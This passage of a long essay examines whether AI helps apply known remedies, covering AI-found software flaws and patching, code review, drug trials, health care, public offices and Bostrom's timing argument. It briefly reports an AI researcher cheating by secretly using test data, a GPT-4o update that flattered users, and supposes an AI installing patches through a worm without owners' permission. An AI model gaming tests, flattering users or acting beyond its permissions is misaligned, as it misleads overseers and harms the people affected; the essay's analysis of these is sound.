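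Money could buy some of the missing time. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic pledged $100 million in free use of its models for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source foundations. Split evenly among the 680 projects, the $4 million would come to less than $6,000 each. Thousands of companies rely on this code and could easily pay for more, but each gets the patch whether or not it contributed, which is Olson's collective action problem again.

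### Patches written by machines

If people are the bottleneck, AI could write the patches too. A patching system reproduces the fault, changes the code, checks that the fault is gone, and runs the program's tests to see whether anything else broke.

In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA tested whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs for seven teams' systems to find. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

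The finalists patched about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found, while open-source maintainers have patched at most 12 per cent of those Anthropic reported. In the contest, a patch had to pass the organisers' checks, but no maintainer had to take responsibility for it afterwards. Later tools have added human review. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its patching agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that a researcher had reviewed each one before it was submitted. Claude Security drafts a patch for every confirmed flaw, but the customer has to approve it.

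Experience so far suggests that the review is worthwhile. Some patches suggested to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely, needed two attempts to fix a flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude noticed strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code without logging in. Anthropic supplied patches, and the maintainers released a fix. Claude then found two gaps in that fix, which the next release closed.

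That repair also cut the amount of OpenSSH code exposed to strangers by about a fifth. Any flaws in that fifth, including undiscovered ones, are now harder to reach, so one change can replace many separate patches. Foege's plan for smallpox similarly needed far fewer vaccinations than vaccinating everyone would have.

A superintelligence might produce patches that need less review, because each could come with a computer-checked proof that it does no harm. But somebody would first have to write down exactly what the program is supposed to do, including the odd behaviour that some users depend on, and nobody has done this for most software.

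### From patch to installation

Installing a released patch takes a lot of work, even inside one firm. Goldman (2026) describes staff filing tickets, patching systems one at a time, tracing how the systems connect and trying not to disrupt the business. Makers of hospital devices and power-grid equipment may also need a regulator's approval, and their customers can't easily switch the equipment off.

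Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws that attackers were already using. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them once a patch was available, and roughly 8 per cent remained open after a year. The figures predate Mythos, but Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, found in October that many companies still take weeks or months to fix flaws. One consultant told Alspach that most clients first asked how to patch faster, but most now want to rethink their whole approach, for instance by working out which flaws an attacker could reach.

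Automatic updates are a known way to speed up installation. Firefox updates itself on most home computers, so its 271 fixes took users almost no effort. Organisations have reason to be more careful. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI could test an update against a copy of a hospital's own systems in an afternoon, if the hospital knows what systems it has.

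Meanwhile, attackers have become faster, though estimates of how much faster differ. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018 and 2019, and five days after it in 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance cites another estimate, in which the median time from public disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours. The starting figures differ twelvefold, so the two estimates must measure different things. Both fell steeply, mostly before AI could find serious flaws by itself.

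The Cloud Security Alliance also states that attackers exploit 28.3 per cent of published flaws within a day. It seems to have misread a VulnCheck figure from early 2025, which covered only flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers never use the great majority of published flaws. Garrity says almost none of the flaws Anthropic has published are under attack, which is good news for now and perhaps another sign that many of them weren't very dangerous.

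### More known flaws, and more or less danger

Finding a flaw adds to the number of known but unfixed problems, so that number can grow even while software gets better. It is a poor measure of danger, which depends on who else can find the same flaws.

As an invented example, suppose a program contains 100 unnoticed flaws, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding each one within a year. On average they find one. Better AI then raises that chance to 10 per cent. If no defenders look for flaws, attackers find ten on average. If defenders use AI to find 60 flaws and patch 20 of them, 80 remain unpatched and attackers find eight on average.

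The defenders' search helped reduce the expected number from ten to eight, but it also left 40 known but unfixed flaws where there had been none. The program is still more dangerous than it was before either side had AI, when the expected number was one. To get back to one, the defenders would have to patch 90 of the 100 flaws. They can't do that by searching alone, because they are now limited by how many flaws they can fix.

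Attackers seem increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too, and that Anthropic is seeing more of these rediscoveries. From January 2027 the company will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update and for findings that no person has reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

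A deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers get a public description of an unpatched flaw. In the example, suppose that publishing an unpatched flaw raises the attackers' chance of using it to 50 per cent, and that without a deadline all 40 known flaws would stay unpatched all year. The deadline then reduces the danger only if it gets maintainers to patch more than 32 of them. Mozilla could probably manage that, but a volunteer with a day job might not. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may add to the pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending any project a large batch of reports.

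A patch also reveals information about the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. It protects people who install it but may leave those who delay in more danger than before. If patches are released faster but not installed faster, the risk could therefore shift onto hospitals and small firms that update slowly.

An AI system acting on its own could bypass the maintainers and owners and install the patches itself. Someone tried this approach in 2003 with Welchia, a worm written to break into Windows computers, delete another worm and install Microsoft's patch. It spread so aggressively that it clogged networks, including the one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. A superintelligence would presumably write a less disruptive worm, but a hospital would still have strangers' software changing its machines without permission, and no easy way to tell whether that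 software was helpful or hostile.

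## AI at work in firms, laboratories and public offices

Unlike most open-source projects, a company can pay people to clear a queue of AI-produced work, or change its own rules. Software companies also use AI more than almost anyone else, so they are a good place to see how much of the extra work makes it through the queue.

### Twice the code, less human review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code.

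*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44 by the end of the study. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by about 50 per cent. Two other methods gave an average gain of only about 15 per cent, but they attribute none of a company-wide surge in early 2026 to AI. The true figure is uncertain, partly because developers chose when to start using AI.

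Human reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company closed the gap mostly with AI, which reviewed about 19 per cent of pull requests before the target and 84 per cent by the end. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

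So the extra code got through partly because people checked less of it, which the company was free to choose for its own code. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. That is somewhat reassuring, but the share of reversals wouldn't reveal problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar tendency in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early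 2024 to below 30 per cent.

He and colleagues regard their company as close to a best case. It put no limit on AI use, and spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. But adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Hospitals and city governments tend to have a lot of old software.

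### From code to something people use

A merged code change helps people only once it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

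| What the developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the user. Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

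These figures fit the weak-link model. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. But they had to assume a weak-link model to calculate it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains.

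*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents from firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their firm used AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's profit, about the same as the year before, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive.

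Respondents may overrate their own productivity, and many won't know how AI has affected their firm's accounts. Some of the benefit may also go to customers as lower prices, which would help people without increasing profit. Still, Tinkoff and colleagues found that the firms reporting the largest gains had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Like a new water system, such a redesign needs managers' time and staff who will accept it.

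### A fix that had been too expensive

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, leaked memory and sometimes crashed, largely because it was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, knew that another language, Rust, would catch many memory-management mistakes before the program ran. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate it, during which they couldn't have fixed or added anything else. He says they would never have done it.

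In May 2026 Sumner translated Bun into another programming language in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes. The finished program had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million automatic checks and work whichever language Bun is written in. At list prices, the computing before the merge would have cost about $165,000. Sumner watched the process, corrected the instructions when something went wrong and merged the result himself.

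Hardly anyone else had to agree to the change, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and so owned the model, the program and an important user of it, the coding tool Claude Code. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Other users were still waiting on 19 July, when the programmer Simon Willison found that Bun's most recent full release dated from 12 May, two days before the merge (Willison, 2026). Sumner's team had meanwhile carried out 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced.

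Bun has since released the Rust version as part of Bun 1.4, which fixes more than 2,900 issues. All of that counts as one release in Demirer and colleagues' measure, so their figure of 30 per cent may understate how much more software AI has helped to deliver.

Sumner works for the company that sells the model, but some of his evidence comes from outside it. Prisma, which runs Bun on its own servers, found that a memory leak in the old version didn't occur in the new one. The bigger reason for caution is that the machines could use tests to determine when they had finished, while a city doesn't have a million automatic checks to show whether a new water system works for every household.

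### New drugs and ordinary care

In drug development, the checks are trials on people. The table compares how drugs usually fare in these trials with how drugs discovered with AI have fared. The usual figures come from an industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020, and the AI figures come from the first count of such drugs, which Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024.

| Stage | Usual length | Usual success rate | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
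|---|---|---|---|
| First trials, mainly for safety | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Second trials, for signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Large final trials | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to count |
| Regulator's decision | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to count |

AI seems to help most before clinical trials begin. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports taking 12 to 18 months to find a molecule worth developing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. If AI saves two years there and nothing later, a process of about 14 years still takes 12. First trials of AI-discovered drugs are promising too, with 21 of 24 succeeding, perhaps because AI is good at avoiding molecules that are toxic or poorly absorbed. If that rate held and everything else stayed the same, a drug's chance of eventual approval would rise from about 8 to 13 per cent. But the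 sample is tiny, and companies decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered.

Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. It went from the choice of a biological target to a first human trial in under 30 months. The results of its second-stage trial came out more than three years later, in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so the drug needs a larger and longer one.

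A superintelligence might choose molecules so well that far fewer failed, and that would help more than designing them faster. It would still have to wait to see whether patients' lungs kept working. Care doctors already know how to give is a more direct test of what AI does for known remedies.

Breast screening is the most encouraging example. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that routine or to one in which AI sorted the images and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. Follow-up results, published in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The health service already had the clinics, patients and treatment, and AI eased the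 shortage of radiologists.

AI can also save patients an appointment. Young people with diabetes need regular eye examinations to prevent blindness, but many never make the extra appointment. In an American trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 young patients either had an AI examination during their ordinary diabetes visit or got a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred. But when the AI found a problem, the patient still had to see a specialist, and only 64 per cent of those patients did.

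Advice to clinicians has had smaller effects. In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues combined 108 studies and found that computerised advice and reminders raised the share of patients getting the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Most of those systems were much simpler than today's AI. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, tested a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions and warned them of likely mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Their patients were not detectably more likely to feel better, perhaps because most would have recovered anyway.

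The Kenyan clinics needed attention from managers to benefit from the tool's advice. At first, clinicians with the tool left about the same share of its most serious warnings unresolved as the comparison group, which couldn't see the warnings. Their share fell to roughly half the comparison group's after Penda had colleagues coach them and managers track who was using the tool.

### Automating research on AI safety

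Several AI companies hope that AI will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. If lack of intelligence is holding this research back, it should speed up as the systems improve. Some forecasters therefore expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, rejects that inference, arguing that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity.

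In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a kind of barrier that more intelligence might not remove. It updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said, and it withdrew the update within days. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. Researchers already had tests for flattery, but the company later admitted that it hadn't made them part of its decision to release a model. It needed a rule requiring someone to act on such tests more than it needed a better test.

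The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and giving in to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train the fault out of a small model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and got back scores on several tests. It could then see what the other copies had tried and improve on it.

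The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, with little loss of general ability. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. The conditions favored the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

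The position paper does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two cover different parts of the work. Chen and colleagues picked faults that already had an agreed test. A computer could mark every attempt, and nobody needed permission to retrain a small model. Under those conditions, a shortage of researchers' time limited progress, and AI made up for it cheaply. The position paper covers the whole effort to make powerful AI safe, in which people must also decide what to test, whether to believe the results and whether to delay a product because of them.

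Results are harder to check on problems that have no agreed test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such problems may contain errors that neither people nor the AI agents notice. Even with good tests, Chen and colleagues caught the AI cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data. They threw those runs out, but they can't know how many others they missed. The value of automated research therefore depends on how much of the remaining danger comes from faults that a test can measure. If most of it does, a short burst of research could accomplish a great deal, though it would not fix faults that nobody has thought to test for.

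### Faster offices and more objections

AI can speed up work inside a public office, even though the office usually can't refuse work or drop a check that the law requires. In Buenos Aires, prosecutors used a system called Prometea to draft opinions in routine cases, and a 2020 study for the Inter-American Development Bank reports that the number they handled rose from 130 to 490 a month. A person still checked each draft. In 2025 the British government said that its tool Extract turned an old planning record into digital data in three minutes, down from one to two hours by hand. Both figures come from the offices that use the tools.

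Offices don't always get more done when their workers finish tasks faster. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the assistant and found no good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

Members of the public also use AI to oppose planning applications. *The Guardian* reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to search an application for grounds to refuse it and write the objection letter. Its founders want to help people who can't afford a planning consultant. Campaigners for housebuilding fear that such tools will bring the planning system to a halt. One planning lawyer had already seen AI-written objections that cited decisions that didn't exist, and checking such citations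 takes work.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that a campaign used an AI platform to send more than 20,000 emails to the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator, opposing rules to replace gas heaters with cleaner ones. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. AI thus helped opponents of a known remedy appear more numerous than they were. The regulator's board rejected the rules in June 2025, but it had also heard from lobbyists and worried residents, so the emails may not have changed the outcome.

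Whether an office gains or loses from AI depends on how much extra work arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planning office has 1,000 staff hours a month. Each application takes six hours to assess and attracts 20 letters, which take 12 minutes each to read and answer. At ten hours per application, the office can decide 100 a month. If AI halves the time for everything, it can decide 200. But if AI also raises the number of letters to 100 per application, each application takes 13 hours, and the office can decide only 77. The office decides more applications than before only if each attracts fewer than 70 letters, three and a half times the original number.

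The office might do better by reorganising the work. English planning decisions are not a vote, so 100 letters making the same point need only one answer. If AI grouped the letters well enough for an officer to spend a minute on each, the office could decide about 214 applications even with the flood of letters. Grouping would help less if objectors used a tool that finds 100 different points, because overlooking a valid one could give the objector a case in court.

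The closest thing to a national test is in Brazil, where courts had about 140 AI projects under way by 2023 and lawyers were using AI too. In 2024 the courts received roughly 39 million new cases and closed almost 45 million, which reduced the backlog to about 80 million. No one has worked out how much AI contributed to the number of new cases or the number closed, and the courts had other programmes for clearing old cases.

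If AI helps people claim benefits they were always entitled to, the extra applications are a good sign, even though they make more work for the office, because people are using the remedy. An office that treated every AI-written letter as a nuisance would turn those people away too.

### Who has to accept the work

The settings differ less in how clever the AI was than in who had to accept what it produced.

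| Setting | What AI supplied | Who still had to check or consent |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | Labour | One engineer, helped by automatic tests |
| Software company | Labour | Its own reviewers |
| Measurable AI faults | Labour | Researchers, helped by automatic tests |
| Breast screening | Labour | Usually one radiologist instead of two |
| Eye examinations | Labour and a saved appointment | Patients, who must still see a specialist |
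| New drugs | Better molecules | Trial patients and regulators |
| Planning decisions | Administrative capacity | Objectors, elected councillors and courts |

The work took days or months when a single owner was short of labour and could check the result. It was delayed when patients had to come back, regulators had to wait for evidence, or objectors had a right to an answer. None of these cases shows AI persuading someone who could block a remedy to allow it, and in Los Angeles, people used AI to try to block one.

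Owning the routines isn't enough by itself. The companies in McKinsey's survey own theirs, and most respondents still saw no effect on profit. The lack of an outside check can also do harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any official looking at the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated decisions and found that 93 per cent were wrong. The system was an ordinary program, much less capable than today's AI. No outsider had to approve its decisions, so people who wanted them checked had to appeal.

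## Expert forecasts, and whether expected help justifies haste or delay

Most surveys about advanced AI focus on when it will arrive. Fewer cover what it would change, and no published survey seems to address whether superintelligence would make known remedies easier to apply. The closest substitute is a set of forecasts about the American economy.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast, for 2030 and 2050, economic growth, productivity, wealth inequality and the share of adults in work or looking for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which was behind the survey, reports in a summary of the same title that 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February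 2026.

### Modest forecasts for very capable AI

Each respondent gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all the jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate its contract. An ability counted only if AI was at least as cheap and reliable as people. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might still delay AI's use.

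The rapid scenario comes fairly close to superintelligence, but the forecasts for it are not dramatic. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in this scenario, against 2.5 per cent overall. By 2050, 55 per cent of adults would be in work or looking for it, down from 62 per cent now, and the richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth. The experts as a whole attributed about half of the fall in participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

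An economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5 is about a fifth larger after 20 years. The extra output would help where a remedy lacks money, but 3.5 per cent is far below the fast path in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. To explain why their overall forecasts stayed close to past trends, economists mentioned slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, policy responses, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies. Several of these are also reasons why known remedies go unused.

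Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Forecasters could disagree about how soon very capable AI will exist, or about what it would do to the economy. For example, two forecasters might both see a 30 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and expect 2 per cent growth otherwise. If one expects 3 per cent growth in the rapid scenario and the other expects 9, their overall forecasts are 2.3 and 4.1 per cent, even though they agree about the technology. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about AI's economic effects. Forecasts also varied more among economists, and among AI experts, than between the two groups.

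Leading models have since begun to finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so some respondents would probably now rate the faster scenarios as more likely. But even as models improve, the disagreement about their effects will continue until those effects appear.

Nobody can check these forecasts before 2030, and the Institute's earlier record is mixed. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters saw a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts saw an 8.6 per cent chance. AI reached it in July 2025. Participants also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air by 2024 than actually was, and expected hydrogen from renewable power to be cheaper than it turned out to be. They underestimated progress in software but were too optimistic about equipment that had to be paid for and built.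 A handful of questions can't establish a general rule, but these errors suggest that people could underestimate a superintelligence's abilities and still overestimate how quickly its plans would be carried out.

The Institute also runs a larger panel that covers adoption and energy. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, and to use about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. These figures describe only how much AI people will use, and a clinic that uses it heavily could still run out of rehydration salts.

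A more direct survey could use the scenario method to ask experts what share of the world's people will have safe drinking water at home in 2040 if AI progress is slow, and what share if it is rapid. The gap between the answers would be a rough estimate of how much experts expect AI to help, though a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

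Some people already treat the expected help as a reason to hurry. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI widely known. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the welfare of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, so delay also leads to deaths that superintelligence could have prevented.

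His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everybody therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom is describing what maximises life expectancy under these assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should accept such a risk.

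The choice of date matters more than the choice between launching now and never. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and s the fraction by which safety research reduces it each year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect

L(t) = 40 · (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) · (1 − p₀(1 − s)^t) · 1,400

more years of life. The first part is the time people live through while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to about 18.6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes eight months, and starting from 50 per cent, it takes more than nine years.

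The table gives the best waiting time in four versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, all with safety improving by 10 per cent a year. Each row after the first keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounts later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
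| Makes life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Makes people wary of gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom also considers the case where safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then test it. In that case the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes. He ends *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that no particular policy follows from the models alone.

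### Slow benefits and smaller benefits

In the model, death rates fall on the day of the launch. Yet Bostrom expects medical advances from AI just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths gradually, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide. A superintelligence would surely shorten those steps but might not remove them.

If we add such a delay to his formula, so that death rates stay the same for 20 years after a successful launch, the best wait in the first version lengthens by only about two months, because the eventual benefit is so large. In the version that discounts later years, it lengthens from 2.6 years to 9.8 at a 20 per cent initial risk, and from 11.3 to 18.5 at 50 per cent. For people who care how soon they benefit, slow implementation is therefore a strong reason to launch later.

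Almost all of the 1,400 years come from reversing ageing, which nobody knows how to do. Existing remedies could add much less. Raising the whole world to Japan's life expectancy would add roughly 12 years at birth. In Bostrom's case where superintelligence adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 to 33 per cent. If those 20 years are put into the timing formula without discounting, the best wait at a 20 per cent initial risk is almost 11 years instead of eight months. At a 50 per cent initial risk, it is more than 19 years.

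The case for haste thus depends mostly on new discoveries. Someone who wanted superintelligence mainly to apply existing remedies would have good reason to wait until it is much safer, and could start on the remedies in the meantime.

### Superintelligence or nothing?

One reader on LessWrong objected that the paper seems to offer a false choice between building superintelligence that promptly solves problems in medicine and government, and not building it and having no hope of becoming wiser or better coordinated. The reader thought that more limited technology, including less autonomous AI, could bring very large benefits, and that each gain in wisdom would make people a little less likely to take a bad gamble later.

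The reader was probably Oliver Sourbut, since the comment recommends his post *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* for a fuller version of the idea. The post proposes identifying which kinds of human reasoning are going badly, from noticing a problem to acting on it together, and designing software to help. It warns that the same software could help bad actors or rogue AI coordinate. One small example of what limited AI can already do is the eye examinations that young diabetics could have during an ordinary appointment.

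The commenter had read only the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. Bostrom partly answers the objection in the full text, where he considers how long the best pause would be if death rates fell sharply before superintelligence was released. In one scenario with a 50 per cent initial risk, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall in death rates is, so readers can't tell how much weight to give this result.

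His result also supports the objection's practical point, because anything that saves lives without superintelligence makes waiting less harmful. Around 13,000 children under five die each day, many from causes that people know how to prevent or treat. That is less than a tenth of all deaths, so saving them would not change the calculation much, but it would not require gambling on superintelligence. The commenter allowed that some obstacles, such as the spread of highly destructive weapons, might be overcome only with superintelligence.

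Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, is harsher. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to finish the system sooner than developers otherwise would. But the paper does not always favour speed. At a 50 per cent initial risk, the best plan in every version in the table is to wait more than six years.

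The paper's results depend most of all on whose welfare it counts. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. An old woman might refuse a gamble that would probably save her, because it could kill her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. But his reply seems to overlook that many people also want humanity to survive after everyone they know is dead. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, but another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude.

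### A philosopher's case against the gamble

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, concludes nearly the opposite, that the hoped-for solutions do not justify taking substantial risks now, such as worsening climate change to build AI faster.

The paper first claims that intelligence isn't a single scale. Bats, bees and people are each good at different things, so a system far ahead in one respect may be useless in another. The paper then considers two kinds of superintelligence. A system as intelligent as possible in every respect might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with climate change. A more limited system might arrive in time but lack some ability that the solution requires.

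Even a machine with the right abilities might not be able to solve poverty and climate change, which are hard partly because many people who follow their short-term interests would have to act differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everybody, and be affordable in the time available. The paper adds that a machine able to find such solutions would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might then choose goals that are bad for people.

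Later developments have weakened the paper's argument about technology. According to the paper, there was no good reason to expect fluent language to lead to scientific creativity or social skill. Since then, AI has out-argued champion debaters by text. It has also found better remedies for seven kinds of AI misbehaviour than experienced safety researchers did, though the test conditions favoured the AI. Progress is still uneven, but it is now much harder to argue that useful superintelligence is too remote to plan for.

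The part about coordination has held up better. The leading developers have had trouble slowing down together, a recent example of capable people with excellent AI failing to act on a shared worry. But the paper's requirement that solutions be acceptable to everyone is too strict. Lead producers never accepted unleaded petrol, and some villagers never accepted smallpox vaccination, but both remedies worked.

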